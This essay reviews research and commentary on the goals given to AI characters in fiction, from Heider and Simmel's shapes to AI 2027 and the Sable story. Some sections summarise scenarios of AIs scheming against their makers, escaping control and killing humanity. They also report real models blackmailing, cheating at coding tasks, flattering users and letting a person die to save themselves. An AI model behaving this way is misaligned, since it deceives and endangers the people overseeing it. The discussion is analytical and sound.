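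### The stories that experts miss

In online interviews in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling asked 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences, literature and other fields which stories about AI were common and which were missing. One scientist said that the two main stories in Hollywood and science fiction were *Pinocchio*, as with Data in *Star Trek*, and *The Terminator*, which is nearly the same pair that Mason chose. The scientist added that both are "much more about people than they are about AI".

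Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied experts' beliefs about stories, not the stories themselves. They also assumed in their questions that some stories were dominant. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which films scholars think of, but they can't show whether those films are typical.

The experts wanted stories about AI in gardening, postal sorting, dating, care for the elderly, plant-based food and meditation. One said that "a lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories". Chubb and colleagues grouped the suggestions into nine themes, none of which is about machines with strange goals. Almost all the experts thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and many felt that it distracted from existing problems. They would probably be as impatient with the paperclip maximiser as with the Terminator, so their complaint about missing stories gives little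 support to the alignment writers' version of that complaint.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* similarly complains that short stories of the past decade or so mostly return to twentieth-century questions, such as whether machines can feel, love or rebel. In Fiona Moore's "The Little Friend" (2022), people deal with rogue medical AIs by giving them space to mourn the patients they have lost. Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), despite its title, is about robots who build a space elevator and move toward a revolt. The essay is a critic's reading and does not count stories. Its list of old questions also includes whether machines will apply our rules too literally, and a story about that could give its AI a nearly alien goal.

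### Finishing the same story

Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, collected new stories, so she didn't have to decide which published works to include. In June 2019 she asked 250 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to continue a story. In half the cases, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In the other half, a different person falls in love with it. In March 2023 she gave the same openings to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and collected 40 stories from each.

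The openings mention what a human feels but not what the artificial human wants, so a writer could have made it love the human back, ignore him or count grains of sand.

All the stories involved a scientific or technological invention, and most were chiefly about romance. Only the human writers wrote about certain other themes, including loneliness (25 stories) and grief (11). In one of these stories, David replaces Amy, who died in a fire, with an artificial double. The new Amy doesn't mind wearing the dead woman's clothes, but she can't bear constant reminders that she is less real than other people, and she wants "to be HER OWN". Her wish resembles Ava's wish for freedom in *Ex Machina*, which the writer had in mind.

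Beguš found the models' stories more progressive about gender and sexuality, but generally less imaginative. In an article for the University of California, Pohl reports that the models repeatedly wrote much the same story with slight changes.

Beguš analysed the stories for themes, gender and sexuality, race and ethnicity, cultural influences and narrative skill, but not for the artificial human's final goal. Researchers could still code the 330 stories for that goal. The stories have an advantage over films because no studio told the writers what would sell. Their main drawback is the prompt about love, which probably steers writers toward human feelings. For this purpose, it might be better to have writers complete the opening "A company switched on a very capable machine. The machine wanted".

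### Which works to count

None of these studies coded the final goals of AI characters, so the claim about frequency still rests on critics' reading and memory. The critics may well be right, but a count would need a better sample than well-known films.

Famous films resemble one another partly for financial reasons. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski as saying that studios approve new films on the basis of past ones and that "the system abhors originality". A list of hits will therefore repeat the same ideas. It also contains only what audiences liked. If viewers prefer familiar motives, the hits will be full of them even if writers have created plenty of AI characters with strange motives in films that flopped or scripts that never reached a studio.

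Researchers can also choose works by looking at which ones people mention, but the selection depends on whose mentions they use. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) analysed 121 mentions of fictional robots in research papers and found that most were neutral or utopian. Those papers give a more positive picture of fictional robots than British newspapers do.

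A study of what writers produce should draw works at random from a broad catalogue that includes magazine stories, games and online fiction. A study of what the public sees should give more weight to works with larger audiences. The results of the two studies could differ quite a lot, because far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read *Friendship Is Optimal*.

### A scheme for coding final goals

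Two coders could independently code each sampled AI, citing a scene or passage for every answer. The table shows how they might code HAL from the film *2001*.

| Question | Answer for HAL 9000 |
|---|---|
| What does the AI want for its own sake? | Unclear: success of the mission, survival, or both |
| Does any human want this for its own sake? | Yes, in either case |
| If not, does a human need or feeling explain it? | Doesn't apply |
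| Is survival an end or a means? | Unclear |
| What emotion does the AI show? | Fear |
| Is the final goal alien? | No |

The coders would mark a goal as alien only if they answered no to both the second and third questions. They would record emotion separately, so that a cold manner wouldn't count as an alien goal.

Coders might disagree about what HAL wants, but they should still agree on the last row, because both candidates are human goals. A scientist whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed treated HAL's behaviour as an error of specification, in which the system put the mission's outcome above the lives of the crew. If that is right, HAL is misaligned, but a human could still have its goal. Counting malfunctioning machines would therefore be a poor way to count machines with alien goals.

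Some characters, such as the ocean in *Solaris*, would remain unclear even in the last row, so the fairest solution is to report a range. If a team coded 200 AIs and found 6 with alien goals and 30 that it couldn't classify, the share with alien goals would be between 3 and 18 per cent of the sample.

The team would also have to decide beforehand what counts as "rarely". Even if it picked 100 AI characters at random and found none with alien goals, the true share with such goals could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

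Characters like Face in *Crystal Society*, who wants only to be adored, would be the hardest to classify. The scheme would classify her wish as a human goal, so the coders would also need to ask whether the AI wants anything else.

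## Alignment writers on fiction, and the scenarios they write

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known complaint about fictional AI, made in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), is that people use stories as evidence about real AI at all. His objection applies regardless of which final goals are most common in fiction. Even if half the novels in a library were about machines that count sand, they would give us no more reason to expect sand-counters than *The Terminator* gives us to expect a robot war.

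Yudkowsky reports that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people first ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some defend the comparison. They say that nobody is claiming the film is true, but a science fiction writer has already done some thinking about the future, so it seems wasteful to start from nothing.

### Why a story isn't evidence

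Yudkowsky argues that a storyteller, unlike a forecaster, can't say "I don't know," although the characters in the story may be ignorant. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, Bob Merkelthud, boards an alien ship, carrying a titanium sword (30 per cent), an iron crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge (45 per cent).

A forecaster who is asked what a very capable machine would want can reply that there are many possibilities and little evidence, but the writer of the scene on Boracay has to decide whether the computer fears death or counts sand. Even in *Solaris*, where Lem came close to saying "I don't know", he had to decide that the ocean would send Kelvin a copy of Rheya rather than, for example, a copy of his old school.

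Each decision of this kind makes the whole story less probable. If a plot depends on ten independent details, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent. But in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on policymakers' use of fictional scenarios, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that readers tend to find an AI scenario more likely the more detailed and vivid it is. They attribute this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

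Forecasters can express uncertainty, but they don't always do so. Montgomery and Nelson mention that Yudkowsky himself once gave a 90 per cent probability that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, a forecast he later called "complete gibberish".

Yudkowsky also objects that nobody has found a reason to consider the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which AIs keep people in capsules. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis. In his illustration, the scenario is a 100-bit proposition, so its odds before any evidence are one to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are one to four, and another eight bits would raise them to 64 to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to pick this scenario out from the alternatives, and someone who begins by asking "The Matrix: yes or no?" has skipped gathering it.

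The figure of 100 bits isn't a measurement, and a vaguer claim, such as that AIs will end up in charge, would need far fewer bits. But the point about selection still holds, because the capsules in *The Matrix* don't come from a sample of real encounters with AI. A historian who generalises from ten slave revolts is using ten real cases, whereas ten fictional robot uprisings provide no observations of how AI behaves.

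His last objection is that stories influence people even when they know the stories are invented. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day of Skynet's attack in the films. Yet when someone proposes building a very smart AI, people bring up the nuclear war in *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case from somewhere similar to Earth.

Yudkowsky caught himself doing this. In a discussion about connecting brains to computers, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has the most advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a fictional character.

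Stories can also determine which questions people ask. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* People who start from *The Matrix* discuss who will win the war and who deserves to. They seldom discuss how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, and the complaint about human-like motives depends on that range. Similarly, the Borg in *Star Trek* have machines in their brains and are cold and pitiless. Viewers wonder whether the future will contain Borg, rather than why a brain implant would make anyone less kind.

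The objections about uncertainty and selection are logical and hold up well. The objection about influence is a psychological claim, which Yudkowsky's essay supports mostly with conversations he has had. He also cites research on priming, in which glimpsing a single word changes people's later judgements, but psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming results. Experiments with film audiences provide better evidence about influence.

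### The good-story bias

Bostrom had raised a related worry, which he called the good-story bias, in *Existential Risks* (2002). If television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, he wrote, people would overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those would feel familiar. His example was humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor. This could be much more probable than a war in which heroes beat the robots, but few people have seen a film about it because "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Bostrom's remedy is to believe a little more in boring futures and a little less in dramatic ones.

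He presents this as a supposition. In the same passage he calls the data on how people estimate risks ambiguous and cites one study whose authors thought the public might be estimating health risks fairly rationally. He adds that even firm evidence about personal risks wouldn't automatically apply to human extinction.

Bostrom's example is about how a story ends, but the reasoning also applies to motives. A machine that hates its makers is a better part for an actor than one that removes them because they are standing on sand it hasn't counted. Someone who follows Bostrom's advice should therefore take the indifferent machine more seriously, along with the even duller machine that never turns on anyone. Alignment writers usually use the good-story bias to cast doubt on happy endings and robot wars, but it can also cast doubt on their own scenarios.

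*Good-Story Bias*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, blames the forecaster rather than the audience, for "optimizing predictions for sounding good as stories". A later post, *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, proposes testing for this bias by asking whether a prediction could be the plot of a successful book or film, whether it would mean living in interesting times, and whether it is due in the next three or four decades. If all three answers are yes, the post advises being a little more sceptical.

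The post compares the film *Contagion* (2011) with the Covid-19 pandemic nine years later. The film-makers consulted a scientist who had helped to eradicate smallpox, yet their virus kills at least a quarter of the people it infects, most of them within two days. Covid-19 killed at most about 1 per cent of infected people under 70, and usually took two weeks or more to do so. The post also describes the AI in *The Matrix* as neither good enough to give people a utopia nor bad enough to kill them all at once, which is convenient for the plot.

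The test is crude. Someone who predicted in 1935 that scientists would build an atomic bomb within ten years would have got three yeses and been right. The test can suggest that a forecaster has been tempted, but readers still have to judge the forecast by the reasons given for it.

### Minds in costume

Science fiction readers have long called unconvincing aliens "humans in funny suits". In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that the phrase refers to an alien's mind rather than its body, so even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if she thinks like a modern English speaker. When he watched *Psycho* (1960), he found its buttoned-up Americans stranger than most television aliens.

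Yudkowsky argues that people predict one another by using their own brains as models, because a human brain is much too complicated to work out in detail. To guess what an angry man will do, they imagine being angry. He calls this "empathic inference". It served our ancestors well because the only minds they had to understand in detail were human, but it fails for a mind whose emotions we have never felt. Before pitying an alien that lacks a sense of humour, he says, readers should remember that they have "never antled", a verb he made up for something humans don't do.

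This is a good explanation of why writers fall back on human feelings, and it fits Zunshine's account of readers. It explains less about goals, since readers can predict the sand-counter's second power cable without feeling anything about sand. Yudkowsky's own example of a "Real Alien" is natural selection, which builds complicated machines without emotions. Biologists learned to predict it, though he says they needed "crushing experimental evidence" and clear mathematics before they stopped putting themselves in its place.

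Yudkowsky claims that writing a strange mind is very hard, but he doesn't say that narrative rules it out, and he thinks some novelists succeed. He recommends Jack Vance, whose humans from other cultures seem to him more alien than most aliens, and mentions Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *The Mote in God's Eye*. He gives no credit for mysterious aliens who do whatever the plot needs.

### Fiction as a tool for thinking

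Omohundro's chess robot and the paperclip maximiser are fictional too. Yudkowsky's objections don't rule them out as long as people use them as thought experiments, to work out what follows from certain assumptions. The chess robot doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such a machine, so Omohundro has to argue for that separately.

A novel can do the same at greater length. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer must obey Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid it to let humans come to harm. When it gains control over matter, it applies them so thoroughly that nobody can die. Without its characters, the novel would still contain an argument about what happens when a machine with a safety rule becomes far more powerful than the people who wrote the rule, whereas many AI films would have very little left.

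Another defence is that fiction lets people examine their fears in public. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* describes this as close to the standard view among scholars of the genre. Once a fear is in a story, people can discuss whether it is plausible, dismiss it if it isn't, and consider it even if it sounded far-fetched at first. But the essay then argues that recent science fiction has been an especially bad place to think about AI. It compares the genre to a charming, semi-retired expert who no longer keeps up with the field but still corrects everyone else.

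Some of its examples weaken the defence considerably. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), a language model contains the complete text of everything it has read. Real models generally don't, but many people think they do, so the story is unlikely to make anyone question that mistake.

Peter Watts's "Malak" (2010) has a subtler problem, because the ordinary English verbs for purposeful action tend to imply a mind. Its main character, Azrael, is an autonomous weapon that eventually attacks its own high command. Watts insists that Azrael has no feelings and wouldn't recognise itself in a mirror. But he also has to describe what it does, so Azrael hesitates, is uncertain, and lets an imposter "think it has succeeded". Even "remorseless" suggests something that might have felt remorse. A writer who corrected that impression every time would have no room for the story.

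Montgomery and Nelson defend fiction on more practical grounds, as an aid to planning. Officials usually estimate how likely each danger is and how much damage it would do. They can go wrong by rounding small probabilities down to zero, as American agencies did with warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. The alternative is to set the probability aside for a while and play through what would happen. In a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, policymakers acted out a smallpox attack and found, among other things, that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients, which was useful to know even if no attack ever came.

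Montgomery and Nelson worry about less disciplined uses of fiction. President Clinton, for example, increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller with a biologically implausible premise. Montgomery and Nelson advise planners to use several scenarios, include some commonplace ones, change as little as possible about the existing world, and say openly which ideas come from fiction.

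Montgomery and Nelson single out the paperclip maximiser as a scenario that gets too much attention. They call it "extraordinarily implausible" and think it crowds out likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. This is slightly unfair, since Bostrom meant to explain why an AI might seize power without being told to. But they also think the story catches on because it is darkly funny. If so, the good-story bias can favour a story about an alien goal as much as one about a vengeful robot.

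### Agent-4, the ambitious researcher

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and the increasingly capable AIs it trains. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a successful competitive forecaster. The group says its goal is "predictive accuracy". They wrote the story one period at a time, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

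They also had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite their material to make it readable, and they joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". They acknowledge that being concrete means showing only one of many possible futures, and Yudkowsky criticizes stories in almost the same words. A title with a year in it can easily be read as a firm prediction. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that they don't know when artificial general intelligence will arrive, that 2027 was only the single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

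In the story, an AI's goals come from its training, which is more realistic than a programmer typing in "make paperclips". OpenBrain first trains its model to predict text from the internet, which teaches it to play the part of almost any author. It then trains the model on tasks, which gives it "drives", such as a tendency to understand the task clearly and to present its results in the best light. The company also writes the Spec, a long document of rules and principles, but nobody can look inside the model to check whether it has absorbed them. By the spring of 2027, a model called Agent-3 is trying to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which isn't always what is good. The researchers suspect that the idea of an AI's "true goals" is an oversimplification.

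Agent-4 appears that September and is better at AI research than any human. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. *AI 2027* warns about anthropomorphism, then compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profits, obeys regulations only as far as he must, and dreams that someone will one day cut the red tape. OpenBrain then finds evidence that Agent-4 is planning to make the next model loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec.

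The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor whose task is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The American and Chinese AIs then strike a deal and jointly build a new system. In 2030, once robots can run the economy and people are in the way, the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Agent-4's utopia covers the Earth in data centres and laboratories. Bioengineered creatures, descended from humans roughly as corgis are from wolves, sit in office-like rooms all day, reading reports of the research and enthusiastically approving of it.

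Those creatures are the strangest thing in the story, and also the best evidence that it was meant to show a goal that training might produce. People had rewarded Agent-4 and its predecessors for work they approved of, so Agent-4 kept some desire for approval after the people were gone. Its goals are mixed, like those of the sand-counter that cares partly about sand and partly about inspectors.

Most of the time, though, readers can understand Agent-4 as the kind of person they may have met at work. Many people love research for its own sake, and many resent rules. Two people classifying Agent-4's final goal would probably record it as "success at research" and label it human, unless they read the last page closely. The scenario encourages this reading by comparing an early model to a scatterbrained employee, Agent-3's statistical tricks to those of human scientists, and Agent-4 to an impatient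 executive. Each comparison predicts behaviour quite well, but the one with the executive also suggests that Agent-4 gets irritated and daydreams, as Watts's verbs do.

### Sable, whose goal stays vague

The second of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is a story about an AI called Sable. In a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the story "a specific sci-fi story" and says it comes with suitable warnings that it is only an example.

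SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes Sable as an advanced reasoning model that has just been trained by a company named Galvanic, which gives it a large set of mathematical problems. Sable reasons in raw lists of numbers instead of words, so its makers can't simply read its thoughts. It escapes the company's control, and humanity later dies in a pandemic of engineered cancer that comes in several waves. The reviewer in The Spectator's *The end is nigh* remarks that the disease's first targets are, "of course", AI researchers.

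The story describes what Sable does in much more detail than what it ultimately wants. This follows from the book's argument that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict", and very unlikely to match ours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which built humans to survive and reproduce and left them with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. If they are right, any specific final goal they gave Sable would almost certainly be wrong, so leaving it vague is the closest a storyteller can come to admitting that the goal is unknown.

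Readers therefore follow Sable through its instrumental goals, such as avoiding correction and gaining resources. But a reader who learns little about the final goal may supply one, most obviously survival or conquest. Skynet's writers also say little about its final goal, though probably for simpler reasons. A coder would have to record Sable's final goal as unclear, even though the book spends several chapters arguing that such goals will be alien.

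AI in Context's 40-minute video of the story makes Sable a little more familiar. According to its notes on how the video differs from the book, it leaves out several plot points for simplicity and changes others to bring Sable closer to existing AI systems. Today's most powerful models lack some abilities, according to the notes, including reasoning in numbers.

By the standards of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, the Sable story is legitimate if he and Soares use it to illustrate an argument rather than as evidence for it. The warnings in the book suggest that they do. But Yudkowsky also claims in the essay that films influence people who know the films are fiction. Anyone who believes this should worry that the Sable story influences readers too, despite the warnings.

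### Alien drives or human drives?

In November 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, attacked the book at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complain that nearly every chapter either begins with a parable or is itself a story. The chapter with the main argument for alien motives contains an 800-word conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words about another imaginary AI, called Mink. They say this chapter contains "effectively zero empirical research".

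Barnett and colleagues found something closer to evidence in the book's online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think fit a theory of "alien drives". Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario to save themselves. Others cheated at programming tasks or flattered their users absurdly, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are "distinctly human, not alien", and point out that Hitler was a real person. They think a theory of "human drives" explains the list better.

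They are right that people have blackmailed and flattered one another for thousands of years, and a list of human vices is an odd choice of evidence for an alien mind. But blackmail, like the locked door on Boracay, doesn't reveal the final goal behind it. The list fits both theories, so it is weak evidence for either.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipated this dispute. In a passage that their critics quote, they call language models a noisy source of evidence, because developers trained them to imitate people and then to act as friendly assistants. They argue that many different goals could lead an AI to play a nice character. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would make anyone suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since many goals, including mass poisoning, could lead a person to share food.

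It's a good joke and a fair objection to groundless suspicion. It works less well as an analogy, because we know a lot about colleagues before they open the tin. They have human brains and human upbringings, and nearly all previous cookies have been safe. The two sides disagree about how much of that knowledge carries over to an AI.

Barnett and colleagues think that training an AI is more like bringing up a child than like evolving a species. Evolution could shape human desires only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. A person raised where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably agree, so their upbringing predicts their values. On this view, an AI trained on human writing and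 rewarded for decent behaviour should mostly end up with recognisable motives. The comparison with evolution predicts the opposite, and both predictions rest on analogy rather than measurement.

When a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, some commenters defended the book. One argued that certain failures would appear only in very capable systems, so demanding examples from today's models misses the point. Another called the alien preferences "a red herring" and wrote that if one human became superintelligent, that person's preferences, probably selfish, would also carry a high risk of disaster.

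The second comment weakens the link between strangeness and danger, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges that link from the other direction. His essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI with fairly alien motives could still be safe, provided they don't lead it to go rogue. In *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, 80,000 Hours lists the essay among critiques of the book. If Carlsmith and the second comment are both right, fiction could be wrong about an AI's motives and still be right about the danger.

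Another reviewer objects to an earlier step in the book's argument. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* says the book never establishes that a capable AI must want anything. The reviewer also reports a finding that might count against his view. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts, and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for whoever had written the transcript. The models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time. When a positive grade would lead to the punishment, they gave one only 3 per cent of the time. If this shows that the models want something, most readers would recognise that want as reluctance to get somebody into trouble.

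### The hopeful ending

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, then added another to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In this "slowdown" ending, a committee that oversees OpenBrain votes to slow the research. The company restricts the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in outside experts, and learns that the model has been working against it. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with a series of models called Safer-1, Safer-2 and so on. People later settle the solar system under a loose world government, in a future similar to the one in *Star Trek*.

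The first replacements are less capable than Agent-4, but they reason in plain English, so the researchers can see when training has produced the wrong goal and correct it. In the scenario, the machines behave well only because their makers specified what they should want and were able to check. They aren't grateful or fond of anyone, and they haven't discovered, as Banks hoped sentient beings might, that altruism is best.

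The friendly AI in *AI 2027* may have a stranger motive than Agent-4. People in any laboratory would recognize Agent-4's ambition, but hardly anyone wants only to follow an employer's rules, as the friendly AI does. Readers are unlikely to notice this strangeness, for the same reason they don't notice it in a contented robot butler. The scenario also includes a Chinese AI that isn't aligned with anyone. It agrees to cooperate in return for resources in distant space, as a sensible human negotiator might.

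Their group has since published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rival companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. Montgomery and Nelson would presumably approve of having more than one scenario. In the slowdown ending, however, an old danger remains, because the Safer models obey a small committee of people.

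## Experiments with readers and viewers

Experiments have tested some of the psychological claims in this debate. Zunshine suggests that readers look to a state of mind to explain a character's behavior before they think of Parkinson's disease. A precursor to this idea is an experiment that used no actors, faces or words.

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel describe a film of about two and a half minutes they made by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time on a lit glass plate. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The large triangle hits the small one repeatedly and follows the disc into the rectangle. The other two shut it in, but it gets out, chases them around the outside and, after they leave, breaks the rectangle to pieces.

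Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and were told only to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and by her last sentence she was calling the large triangle "he". Two saw the shapes as birds, and the others saw them as people. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, the girl hides indoors, and the couple eventually escape, leaving the first man "blinded by rage and frustration".

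Only this group answered unprompted. Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as people, and then asked questions such as why the triangles fought. The answers were surprisingly similar. Thirty-five women described the large triangle as aggressive in some way, and 33 said that the disc went into the house to hide or to get away from the fight. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman. When asked why the large triangle broke the house, 34 wrote that it was angry because the others had escaped. One answer instead gave an instrumental reason, that the triangle had decided the house wasn't a strong enough trap.

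A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards and also had to say what kind of person each shape was. All but two again described human actions, but they no longer agreed on the plot. One saw a prisoner escaping execution, another saw parents arguing over a child, and a third saw the shapes as Man, Woman, Evil and Fate. Reversing the film seems to have obscured the clues to any particular motive, so viewers supplied different human ones.

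Heider and Simmel planned their film to include a fight and a chase. They used those words in their list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Viewers would probably have been less likely to see jealous lovers in shapes that moved at random. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many later researchers used the original film, so a good part of the later work depends on one short clip.

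Still, the result supports Zunshine's account of the reader's first guess. It doesn't show whether people can follow a more unusual motive once someone explains it, because nobody had suggested one for the triangle to the women in 1944.

### When people see a human mind

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors affect when people anthropomorphise. The first is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first, especially when something looks or moves like a person. They can correct the resulting guess if they know something about how the thing works and have a reason to make the effort. The second factor is the wish to explain and predict what something will do, which is stronger when it behaves unexpectedly. The third is the wish for company, so lonely people should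 see minds in more things.

A film about an AI can involve all three conditions. An actor or a warm voice makes the AI seem human, and the plot gives viewers something unpredictable to explain. The last condition is loneliness. Because the theory is about the person doing the anthropomorphising, a viewer's loneliness would matter more here than that of a character such as Theodore in *Her*.

The account also allows for people to correct themselves, and there is some evidence that they can. Three studies by Yam and colleagues (2021) start from the finding that human-like robots are unnerving partly because people credit them with feelings. In one study, participants who were told to think of a humanoid robot as lacking human qualities found it less uncanny, apparently because they saw less feeling in it. A field study with hotel guests in Japan, who dealt with real robots, also found that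 the unease could be reduced this way. These studies concerned feelings rather than goals, and none of the participants were following a story. But if an instruction can weaken the habit of seeing human qualities in a robot, a novelist should be able to weaken it too.

### A broom goes out for the evening

People may easily attribute a motive to a character and still not care about the character. The experiment behind *Empathy for the inanimate* tested how much they care, and Trompenaars (2021) describes it in full in *Bringing stories to life*. He commissioned four short Dutch stories from experienced amateur authors without telling them the purpose. He then made a second version of each by replacing a person with an object, or an object with a person, and changing almost nothing else. A girl who reluctantly goes out for the evening with her brother became a broom, and a hospital patient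 became a painting. A garbage bin fed up with its office job and terrible co-workers became an office worker, and a toy car that dreams of flying became a little boy.

Two hundred Dutch speakers, with an average age of 24, each read four stories, two about people and two about objects. After each story they rated statements such as "I felt sympathy for the main character", and Trompenaars averaged 11 of these ratings into a score for emotional engagement. Stories about people scored higher, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (the coefficient for a living main character was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.12).

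The readers also answered 12 simple questions about the plots, which Trompenaars included only to check that they were paying attention. Of the 200 readers, 196 got more than nine right. They could evidently follow a story about a broom, but they felt less for the broom. This fits a preference for human characters much better than a need for them.

However, the experiment changed the character's body, not its motives. The garbage bin hates its co-workers and plans a daring escape, much like Ava in *Ex Machina*. Strange goals therefore can't explain the objects' lower scores. If anything, the result casts some doubt on the idea that writers give machines human motives to keep an audience interested, because readers cared less about these objects than about people even though the objects had human motives.

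Trompenaars also compared stories whose main character mostly acts (an Agent, in linguistic terms) with stories whose main character mostly perceives and feels (an Experiencer). He expected Agents to be more engaging overall, but the difference wasn't significant. Being an object lowered engagement with a character more in the Agent stories. This interaction was only just significant, with a coefficient of 0.29 and a t-value of 2.05, against a threshold of 1.96.

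His explanation is that a bin with an escape plan violates two expectations, because readers don't expect a bin to act or to have the feelings that its plan implies. A painting that only watches and feels violates just the second. He describes the larger loss of engagement as stronger defamiliarization, but the questionnaire measured only engagement and related kinds of absorption, so he inferred the strangeness from the lower scores.

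Most AI characters in film have to act, because a computer that only watched a spaceship's crew would give them little to respond to. On a straightforward reading, an AI should therefore lose more of the audience's sympathy than an object that stays on the wall, and it might keep the most sympathy as an observer, like the ship that narrates much of *Aurora*.

There are two reasons to doubt this reading. The comparison depends on only four stories, and in one of the two Experiencer stories, about a toy car, the hero acts nearly as often as it perceives or feels (29 per cent of the relevant verbs against 32). The explanation may also fail for computers. Brooms don't go out for the evening, but computers already lock doors and land aircraft, so a computer that acts would violate few expectations. A computer that feels would be more surprising, and the penalty might therefore be larger for Experiencers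 than for Agents, the reverse of the result for the broom.

Repeating the experiment with robots could settle this fairly easily. It would be even more useful to keep the garbage bin as it is and change only its goal. In one version it could want to get away from its colleagues, and in the other it could want to count every sheet of paper anyone has ever thrown away. If readers understood both versions but cared much less about the second, that would be good evidence that alien goals lose audiences.

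People who had read more books in the past year distinguished between objects and people just as much as everyone else did, although Trompenaars had broadly expected experienced readers to be more tolerant of such a bin. They were also less engaged overall, which he attributes to their noticing that the stories weren't very good.

Explaining what a machine is thinking may not win back readers' sympathy. In *Reader reactions to psychological perspective* (2020), readers judged characters to be less reasonable when the narrator gave access to their minds. The proposed explanation is that readers who get little access draw their own conclusions, which were presumably more generous than the author's. Viewers may therefore sympathize more with HAL because the film never settles why it kills. The same study found that first-person narration made readers identify with a character less, whereas Trompenaars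 cites earlier research in which it generally increased identification. It is therefore unclear whether letting a machine tell its own story would make it more or less sympathetic.

### The "killer robots" label

People can enjoy a story and understand every motive in it without changing their beliefs, so the claim about influence needs evidence of a change that lasts after the story ends.

Fiction can pass on false information. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues review experiments in which people read a story and soon afterwards took a quiz about the real world. Readers used information from the story in their answers, even when it was false. When one team changed the setting to a fantastic world, readers still did this, but less often. Yudkowsky was therefore right that people can generalise from a story they know is invented, though an obviously invented world seems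 to make this less likely. The quizzes tested facts, which are simpler to pick up from a story than a view of what machines want.

The best-known experiment on fictional robots and politics concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting people's memories of films. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the experiment in Good Authority. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so they would have had fictional robots on their minds, and the other half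 answered it afterwards.

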